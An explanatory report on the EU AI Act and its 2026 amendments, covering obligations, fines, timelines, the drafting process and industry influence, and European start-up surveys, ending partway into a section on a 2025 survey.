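# The EU AI Act and European technology firms: what practitioners say and what the evidence shows

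## What does the AI Act require of a European company, and from when?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages over several years. It binds companies in all 27 member states directly, though each state appoints its own authorities to enforce most of it. Many European founders, engineers and investors say that people outside their industry wrote the law and that it holds European firms back; others in the industry disagree. Much of the disagreement is about duties that had not yet started in December 2026.

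The dates also cause the most confusion, because the law changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Many web pages still give the old date.

### Providers and deployers

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most duties then depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. In the example that the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* offers, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a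 bank that uses the tool is the deployer. (The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes its laws.)

A provider's home country makes little difference to its duties under the AI Act. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and firms abroad when people in the EU use what their systems produce (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the July changes marked). An American company selling an AI system in Germany therefore has the same duties as a German one. The European firm usually has to comply earlier in its life, because the EU is its home market, while the American firm can grow at home first.

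The Act exempts AI for purely military or national security purposes, AI that serves only scientific research, and development work before a product goes on the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Private, non-professional users have no duties as deployers. Systems under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

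Three invented companies illustrate the usual cases. A start-up in Lisbon, with twelve staff and €2 million in yearly turnover, sells software that screens CVs and ranks job applicants. A firm in Kraków, with sixty staff and €8 million in turnover, makes customer-service chatbots using a large language model rented from a bigger company. A manufacturer near Stuttgart, with 600 staff and €140 million in turnover, makes industrial pumps and develops no AI. It buys the Lisbon software for hiring, the Kraków chatbot for its website, and a camera system that spots scratched casings on the production line. The Lisbon and Kraków firms are providers, and the manufacturer is the deployer of all three products.

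Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, even if it writes no code, when it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or starts using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. If the manufacturer used its general chatbot to score job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use.

### The four levels of risk

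The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

At the top stand nine banned practices. The Act prohibits:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- the exploitation of vulnerable people
- social scoring
- predictions that a particular person will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face databases
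- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Several of these bans have narrow exceptions. The ban on emotion recognition is the most likely to affect an ordinary employer. Under it, the manufacturer near Stuttgart may not buy software that infers its workers' moods from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

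The AI Omnibus added the last ban on the list, which covers more than apps built to make such images. A provider also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. If the Kraków firm added an image generator to its chatbots, it would need such safeguards before release.

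A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Lawyers call these stand-alone systems. The Commission's page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the Lisbon start-up is in this tier. Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task such as putting CVs into a uniform format. To use the exemption, the provider must write down its reasoning and register the system. Software that profiles individuals cannot be exempt, which rules out most tools that rank applicants. In May, the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help firms classify their systems.

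AI also counts as high-risk when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale, such as a medical device or a lift. The AI Omnibus narrowed this group by excluding components that only assist users, improve performance or check quality, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved machinery out almost entirely. AI in machines will instead follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by 2 August 2028. If the manufacturer built an AI safety cut-off into its pumps, most of the rules would be in that regulation.

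Article 50 sets transparency duties for limited-risk systems. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Deployers must label deepfakes, meaning realistic artificial images, audio or video of existing people, places or events. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation where the law allows it must tell the people concerned. The Kraków firm must build a notice into its chatbots and mark the text they generate. The manufacturer must label any promotional video it publishes in which an artificial copy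 of its chief engineer speaks.

All other AI systems are free of specific requirements. When it proposed the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this group (European Commission, 2025). The manufacturer's scratch-spotting camera is one example. Whatever the risk, all providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but under the AI Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level.

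### What a high-risk provider has to do

For the Lisbon start-up, placement in the high-risk tier means a programme of work that begins before the first sale and lasts as long as the product. The main duties are these:

- Risk management. The provider identifies what could go wrong, reduces it, and keeps reviewing the result. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator, describes a continuous process over the system's whole life. One risk for the start-up is that the software marks down applicants with career breaks.
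- Data governance. Training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria, and the provider must look for bias in them. If no other data will do, it may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.
- Documentation. Before sale, the provider writes a technical file that lets an authority check the system against the law. It also gives deployers instructions for use and builds the system so that it keeps logs.
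- Human oversight. The design must allow a person to understand the system's output, overrule it and stop the system.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, at a level suited to the purpose.
- A quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for all of the above.
- Conformity assessment. The provider shows that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, the sign that a product conforms to EU rules. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated articles, also lists registration and corrective action.
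- Monitoring after sale. The provider collects evidence on how the system performs in use, corrects faults and reports serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, and also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of unlawful discrimination by the CV software could count.

Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor for their conformity assessment. The Lisbon start-up assesses its own software. Makers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure that their sector's law already prescribes.

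Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties manageable. They are European technical standards that turn a general phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and the law presumes that a firm following one meets the matching duty. The standards were late, which was the main official reason for the postponement. Small firms may also document their systems on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept, and follow parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way.

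The manufacturer near Stuttgart has fewer obligations as the start-up's customer. Article 26, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires it to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must keep the system's logs and tell applicants that it uses the system to help decide about them. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using high-risk AI at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A rejected applicant can ask the manufacturer to explain what part the software played in the decision.

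### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, such as the large language model behind the Kraków chatbot. The company that provides such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

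That top group consists of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training a model has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can also place a smaller model in the group. The provider of a model in the group must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

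The AI Omnibus left these duties and the threshold unchanged. A provider may show that it complies by following a code of practice that the Commission has judged adequate. Building on a rented model does not make the Kraków firm the model's provider, and the firm can expect documentation from the company that is.

### Fines

The Act sets three maximum fines for companies that sell or use AI systems, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover. For most companies, the higher amount applies. The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million), according to the copy of Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

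The AI Omnibus gave part of this relief to a new class, small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note, defines them as larger firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The manufacturer near Stuttgart is one. The lower cap covers small mid-caps for ordinary breaches but not for banned practices, which produces a steep jump:

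| Breach | General ceiling (the higher applies) | Lisbon start-up, €2m turnover | Manufacturer, €140m turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35m or 7% | €140,000 | €35m |
| Most other duties | €15m or 3% | €60,000 | €4.2m |
| False or incomplete information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €20,000 | €1.4m |

These are maximum fines, and the authorities must keep each one proportionate. The manufacturer could be fined up to a quarter of its yearly turnover for using AI to read its workers' emotions, while the start-up's maximum fine for poor documentation is roughly the yearly cost of employing one junior worker.

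Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, under a different article, and the lower cap for small firms does not apply to these fines. A European start-up that trains its own general-purpose model could therefore be fined up to €15 million, however little it earns.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the July amendment, it is also the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. The Kraków firm answers to the Polish authority because it rents its model from an unrelated company.

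### The calendar

The dates below come from the European Union's text of the AI Omnibus and the parts of the original Act that it did not change. Law firms' notes written after the Omnibus was published, including Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), give the same dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty on staff understanding of AI |
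| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including chatbot notices, deepfake labels and machine-readable marks for newly launched generators; the AI Office's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
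| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025; deadline for each member state to have a supervised test scheme for new AI (a "sandbox") |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The labelling dates are the easiest to mix up. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations that the postponement did not cover most transparency duties. For example, the Kraków firm's chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines since 2 August 2026. If the firm launched its product before that day, it had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. That grace period is now over, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*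 (2026).

If a provider lawfully sold or supplied at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties for such systems start, it may keep selling that type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The Lisbon start-up could in principle use this exemption for a version it releases before 2 December 2027. A software firm that keeps changing how its product ranks people probably cannot rely on it for long.

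In the official text, the 2030 date is part of this same rule and only ends the exemption for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities. A table by the law firm Cooley presents it as a new deadline for all high-risk systems for public authorities, including new ones. A company that first sells a benefits-scoring tool to a city council in January 2028 has to comply from the first day.

In December 2026, nearly all the duties the AI Act will ever place on the chatbot maker already apply, but only a few of the manufacturer's do. The start-up has the heaviest duties of the three but has not yet had to perform any of them, so anything it has spent on the high-risk rules so far has been for preparation.

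### The GDPR

All three companies are also subject to an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It governs personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a CV, a customer's chat history or a staff file. A company needs a legal ground to collect or use such data, for example consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must tell people what it does with their data, keep no more than it needs, protect it, and let people see, correct and in many cases delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR binds any company in the EU that handles personal data, with or without AI and however low the risk, as well as companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track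 their behaviour there. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, apart from narrow provisions such as the one on using sensitive data to correct bias, so the Lisbon start-up must satisfy both laws for every CV it reads.

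## Who wrote the AI Act, and how much say did industry have?

Many of the practitioners who object to the AI Act also object to the people who wrote it. They say career officials and politicians wrote a law about a technology they did not understand, then left the details to think tanks. Neo Christopher Chung, an AI researcher and founder in Warsaw, told Cutler, who was writing for the investment firm Air Street Capital, that the EU draws up a broad framework and then "outsources its implementation to advisory organizations", while most people wait for someone to tell them how to comply.

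Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs and now an investor, calls the Act "a dog's dinner". His reason, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, is that the Commission proposed the law before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then added rules for generative AI instead of asking whether they needed a different law. Clegg spent five years on the Commission's staff and another five in the European Parliament.

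Similar complaints appear in a more systematic study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Criticism of the legislative process was one of the categories in its analysis, although the study found broad support for the law's aims.

These complaints conflate three claims: that industry had no part in writing the Act, that small firms had none, and that the people who wrote it had never built a product. The evidence for each is quite different.

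### The expert group of 2018 and 2019

The European Commission began in March 2018 by inviting applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which would draft ethics guidelines and recommend policy. In the call, the Commission planned for up to 30 members and said their work would not bind it. Nearly 500 candidates applied, and in June it appointed 52, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

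Business got about half the seats on the EU's AI ethics group. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with the lobby associations. Ethicists had only four seats, and groups concerned with consumer or civil rights had ten. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 members from business, along with 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. EUobserver's figures add up to 56, perhaps because some members joined after the start. Internal documents that EUobserver saw indicate that the Commission initially wanted more civil society experts and fewer companies.

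Most of the companies were large. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists Bosch, BMW, Bayer, AXA, Google, IBM, Orange, SAP and Santander, among others. SAP, the German software company, was linked to the group through an employee, the lobby association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

The members included Jakob Uszkoreit of Google Brain, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Both attended the opening session in Brussels, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). The members agreed there that their guidelines should support innovation and avoid both too much regulation and too little. They also asked for a single set of rules across Europe,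 so that companies would not face different ones in each country.

The group's best-known quarrel was about red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to propose them. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI that hides that it is AI. The final guidelines contain neither the term "red lines" nor the word "non-negotiable". Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to walk out over the wording. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, in particular. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, and described the group to EUobserver as "very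 diverse". Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, so their account is partisan, but the deletion is clear from the text.

This is the main evidence for the opposite complaint, that large companies had too much influence. EUobserver added that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Two of them, Luciano Floridi of Oxford and Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, denied that this created a conflict of interest. In an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* page, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

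Industry's win did not last. The guidelines had no legal force, and the Commission included only five of their seven requirements in its draft law. The AI Act now bans social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. It also requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act therefore bans or restricts most of what Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out, though military AI is the obvious exception.

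### The consultation and the first draft

The Commission next published a policy paper, the White Paper on AI, and took comments on it from February to June 2020. It received 1,215 answers to its questionnaire, 84% of them from within the EU, and more than 400 position papers. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 42% of respondents wanted a new law, another 33% thought existing law might have gaps, and 3% thought it fully sufficient. Small and large companies disagreed sharply.

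| Respondents | Saw a need for new legislation | Wanted new duties only for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 56% | 39% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 41% | 53% |
| All business and industry | 19% | 55% |
| Large companies | 11% | 63% |

Small firms were almost four times as likely as large ones to see a need for new legislation. They were also more likely to support revising the EU's product liability rules to cover AI (62% against 32%). These results cast doubt on the idea that Brussels imposed a law on start-ups that none of them wanted, but they are not strong evidence that start-ups in general did want it. The respondents chose to take part, and small firms that fill in a Commission questionnaire are unlikely to be typical. They were also judging an idea in 2020, and might have answered differently if they had read the Act's 113 articles.

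Businesses got part of what they asked for. They preferred to assess their own systems, and under the Act most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems do. They also objected to treating recruitment as high-risk in every case, but got only the exemption for narrow tasks. They most often asked for a clearer definition of "high-risk", and the Commission did not publish its draft guidelines on this until May 2026.

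Politicians pushed for the law. Ursula von der Leyen promised one on becoming Commission president in 2019. The European Council, where national leaders meet, asked for clear rules on which uses count as high-risk, and in October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that included its own draft of a regulation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal of April 2021, cites all three. It also describes respondents to the consultation as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is a fair description of the respondents as a whole, but hardly of the large companies among them.

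Two ethicists from the Commission's expert group also complained, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper.

### General-purpose models after ChatGPT

The Commission's draft had no rules for foundation models, the large models that the Act calls general-purpose. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, said in a summer 2024 interview (IESE Insight, *Artificial intelligence in Europe*) that the Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which make EU law together, added rules for them because ChatGPT had appeared.

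OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about a week before the ministers settled their version of the law. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on Silicon Continent, a blog about the European economy, draws on an interview that Mazzini gave to the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. It describes "enormous time pressure" and talk of apocalypse in the months that followed. The mandates of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to show voters a finished law. Lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to a text whose risk categories dated from before such models mattered.

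The account is slightly oversimplified, since the ministers had been working on provisions for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. But Mazzini's description of how negotiators chose the threshold for systemic risk suggests haste. He told IESE that they had to decide "very quickly" how to separate the most powerful models from the rest, and settled on the computing power used in training as the only somewhat clear criterion. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the same measure and played a key role in their thinking.

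The dispute peaked that November, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Two young companies that built large language models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had argued for much the same, and other European firms had protested in an open letter earlier in the year. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

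The three governments lost on their main point. The deal of December 2023 placed binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers of the most powerful models. It let providers use codes of practice to show that they comply, and its lighter rules for open-source models suited Mistral, which was then releasing models for anyone to download. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this resulted from lobbying. Still, the governments of the EU's two largest economies argued Mistral's side when the company was less than a year old, which few start-ups could expect. Investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023.

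### The Code of Practice

Chung's remark about think tanks concerns the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments on transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts wrote it. According to the European Commission's notes on the process, the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from volunteers.

The chairs were mostly academics. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, led the group on technical risk mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament with a fellowship at Stanford, led the one on risk management inside companies. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes both roles. Euronews (2024) also named Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford's centre for the study of foundation models. The vice-chairs included Markus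 Anderljung from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Privitera from the KIRA Center in Berlin, both research institutes of the kind Chung has in mind.

Chung is therefore largely right about who did the drafting, but companies had plenty of chances to comment. The AI Office received almost 430 submissions before drafting began, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and about 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September 2024. They included model providers, firms that build on other companies' models, academics and civil society groups. In each of the three drafting rounds that followed, participants could speak in their working group or send written comments within two weeks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the final count as 13 expert authors and over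 1,000 contributors. The Act had already set the duties, and the Commission kept the power to judge whether the Code met them.

Industry groups found the drafts too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought their authors were too deferential to technology companies, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted.

Most of the big developers signed the Code anyway. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, including several smaller European companies such as Pleias and LINAGORA from France and Black Forest Labs from Germany. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code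 created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies may have signed because it was easier than staying out, not because they liked the text. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to prove that it meets them. But 28 companies, some of them tiny, are unlikely to have signed a document that they thought impossible to follow.

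### The standards committees

The harmonised standards will affect engineers more than any other part of the system. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, to write them, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send delegations to the committee.

Taking part in standards work requires more time than money. An expert may spend years in meetings, usually while paid by an employer. Large companies and consultancies can spare the staff, and those that will sell products under the standards have good reason to do so. A start-up with twelve staff can rarely spare an engineer. The EU funds an organisation called Small Business Standards to represent small firms, and others to represent consumers and trade unions. The Act also requires those who write the standards to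 seek a balanced representation of interests.

Mazzini told IESE that the Commission and the member states would have to help smaller companies take part. Hacker and colleagues likewise list stakeholder representation as one of four issues with the standards, alongside their complexity, accessibility and lateness. The committee's work depends on people from industry, so the complaint that outsiders make the rules does not hold, at least for this part of the system. The doubt is whether those people come from enough different kinds of company.

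### What the Act's main author now criticises

Mazzini, who left the Commission in July 2024, gives the most damaging testimony about the Act. Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, written for the venture investor Brighteye, presents two conversations in Mazzini's own words. In the first, Mazzini recalls that policymakers' knowledge of AI varied widely. Some "struggled to differentiate between automation and intelligence", while others focused on extreme, hypothetical risks. The Parliament and the Council each arrived with compromises they had already fought over internally, and "instead of refining the regulation, they kept adding to it".

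Mazzini's example is the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which the Parliament added to the Commission's proposal. He thinks that the technology could help pupils learn, that the GDPR already limited the dangers, and that well-defined safeguards would have been enough.

In the second conversation, also written up by Spence, Mazzini says he would have regulated sector by sector, starting with a few clearly defined high-risk uses, and exempted companies below a certain turnover from some duties. He argues that without such a threshold, the Act favours large companies that can afford to comply. He also says the drafters barely discussed whether companies might move abroad. The question came up "more in passing than in strategy", because the prevailing theory was that people would use more AI if they could trust it.

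Mazzini went further in the newspaper interview. Silicon Continent quotes him calling to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else to change the Act substantially. He had come to doubt whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology, and would have preferred to close specific gaps in existing law. He had been much milder a year earlier in the IESE interview, defending the Act's reliance on standards and conceding only that it had probably not found the right balance for small companies.

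Mazzini's account of confused lawmakers deserves weight because he was an insider, but he also has an interest in blaming the later stages. The Commission's own proposal contained the broad scope and the high-risk list, including education and hiring. Silicon Continent makes this point, as does Erixon in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, a commentary for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. Erixon recalls Mazzini as a thoughtful official but does not accept that the late rules on general-purpose models are the only problem. He thinks the basic legal concepts are also faulty, and that the Commission's analysis contained very little about how the Act would interact with the many other EU laws that already govern data and products.

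### Which of the three claims holds up

Companies advised the Commission before there was a draft, lobbied while the Parliament and the Council negotiated, and now help to write the standards and codes, so the claim that industry had no part is false. They did not always get their way, which probably explains some of the anger about "outsiders".

The claim about small firms is closer to the truth. A few had people in the expert group. Loubna Bouarfa ran OKRA, a start-up that sold AI software to drug companies, and the Canadian start-up Element AI also had a seat. Well-known large companies far outnumbered them. DigitalEurope, the most vocal industry member of the group, was an alliance of 65 large companies and several national trade associations. The Act also looks like the work of people who seldom heard from small firms. Mazzini remembers some discussion of special treatment for them,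 which produced only limited provisions, such as priority access to supervised test schemes. He may overstate the point, since an exemption by size would have been hard to defend for a start-up whose software rejects job applicants. Nine respondents to the 2020 consultation warned against any exception for that reason.

The claim about experience holds for the people who decided on the Act, but not for their advisers. Mazzini, the Act's main author, is a lawyer with degrees from Pavia, Milan and Harvard who worked at the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice. He also spent some years in the United States with a development project and, according to EY's biography, helped advise start-ups on emergency communications and smart energy. IESE Insight reports that he worked in technology start-ups, which he credits with giving him an entrepreneurial outlook seldom found in EU institutions.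 Even by that account, he had been close to people who build products but was not an engineer himself. The elected politicians and ministers who then rewrote the draft included few engineers or founders.

Lawmakers' lack of experience building AI matters less than critics suppose. Legislators have rarely made the things they regulate, such as drugs or lifts, so they rely on specialists. The specialists they consulted on the AI Act included a Turing Award winner and a researcher who co-wrote the transformer paper. The stronger criticism is that lawmakers in 2023 left themselves too little time to learn from them.

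### Why the law is hard to undo

The Act's own author wants it stopped, but the EU is not reconsidering it. Silicon Continent's explanation starts with money. The EU's budget is about 1% of its members' combined income, and the Union cannot levy taxes directly, so its institutions exert influence through rules. An ambitious official in a department with little money and limited powers earns promotion by getting a regulation passed. Members of the Parliament are glad to work on the Commission's proposals, and ministers like to be seen acting. Once a law exists, repealing it would require the people who negotiated its details to admit a mistake.

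This is a plausible account of why the EU produces so many rules, but it explains the AI Act less well, because national leaders and the Parliament had asked for the law before the Commission drafted anything. The claim that the system has nothing to encourage it to correct itself was also too pessimistic. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, a couple of months after Mazzini's newspaper interview, and by July 2026 the EU had postponed the high-risk duties and trimmed some others. But the changes kept the risk categories and the rules for general-purpose models, and added a new ban, so the blog has been right so far that Brussels would not dismantle the law.

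## What do European founders and developers say in surveys?

Chung, Clegg and Mazzini speak only for themselves. Trade associations that want EU rules changed also use surveys, which are meant to show how many companies share such views. Three of these surveys, from 2022, 2025 and 2026, asked founders and developers directly about the rules. An organisation with an interest in the result ran or helped to publish each survey. The answers are still useful, but readers need to check who responded and exactly what they were asked.

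### 113 start-ups in 2022

The oldest of the well-known figures comes from *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022), which found that 16% of European AI start-ups would consider giving up AI or leaving the EU. Liebl and Klein both worked for appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. National AI associations from six countries and three start-up centres supported the project. The survey covered 113 start-ups and other AI companies from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. They responded between mid-October and mid-November 2022, before ChatGPT came out and while the Act was still a draft.

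The survey asked firms what impact they foresaw and how they would respond. Firms could choose several answers, and the 113 firms chose 142 in total. In the summary, 16% consider stopping AI development or relocating, but the body of the same publication gives a figure of about 12%. Both figures are consistent with roughly 18 answers, which is 16% of 113 firms but under 13% of 142 answers. The number of firms may be lower than 18, because a firm that chose both "shutdown" and "relocation" would be counted twice.

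In about half the answers, companies expected the Act to slow their AI work. In about 16%, they expected a positive effect on their business, slightly more than the share that mentioned stopping or leaving. The summary omits this result. One answer option was also badly worded, because it was labelled "neutral impact" but stated that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits.

Some of the other findings are now out of date. A third to a half of the firms thought their main product would be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5–15% of AI systems would be. The firms classified themselves from a draft, and the final law exempts some narrow tasks that the draft might have covered. Another 45% figure, for firms that considered their system "general purpose", reflects the definition Liebl and Klein gave them, which covered anything that performs a widely useful function such as speech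 recognition or translation. The final rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, and few of those start-ups would count as providers.

Liebl and Klein also reported that 73% of investors expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. That is about 11 of 15 venture capital firms, though the chart for this question shows only 14 answers. Only 60% of the investors had looked into the Act beforehand, and those only superficially. The investors had also just read in the questionnaire that about 38% of start-ups expected to be high-risk and another 17% thought they might be, which probably made their answers gloomier.

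One investor said their fund had already moved its first large investment in a high-risk European AI start-up to the United States, purely because of the risk of such rules. Another advised founders to put their intellectual property in an American parent company, and a third wrote, "Don't worry."

Whittaker pointed out in *EU AI Act*, a lawyer's note on the survey, that moving abroad would not have released these companies from the Act. To escape it, they would also have had to give up their European customers.

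The most informative part of the publication is an interview with a healthcare start-up that was developing software to warn doctors when pressure was about to rise in a patient's brain. Under EU law on medical devices, the company expected to pay €300,000–400,000 for certification and to wait about a year before an assessor could start. The only project it had cancelled was a tool that predicted how much blood hospitals would need. It dropped the tool because of the GDPR, as the hospitals' data protection officers had no means of releasing the data. The AI Act was a third worry, and the founders were thinking of moving to AI for music and other creative work.

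### The App Association's survey of 2025

The most detailed of the three surveys is The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). The App Association (ACT) is a trade group in Washington that says it represents small app developers. It commissioned the polling firm TechnoMetrica, which surveyed 557 owners and senior managers of small technology companies online between 26 August and 7 September 2025. The companies had at most 250 staff and less than $35 million in revenue. Of these companies, 118 were in Germany, 110 in France, 123 in the United Kingdom and 206 in nine other EU countries.

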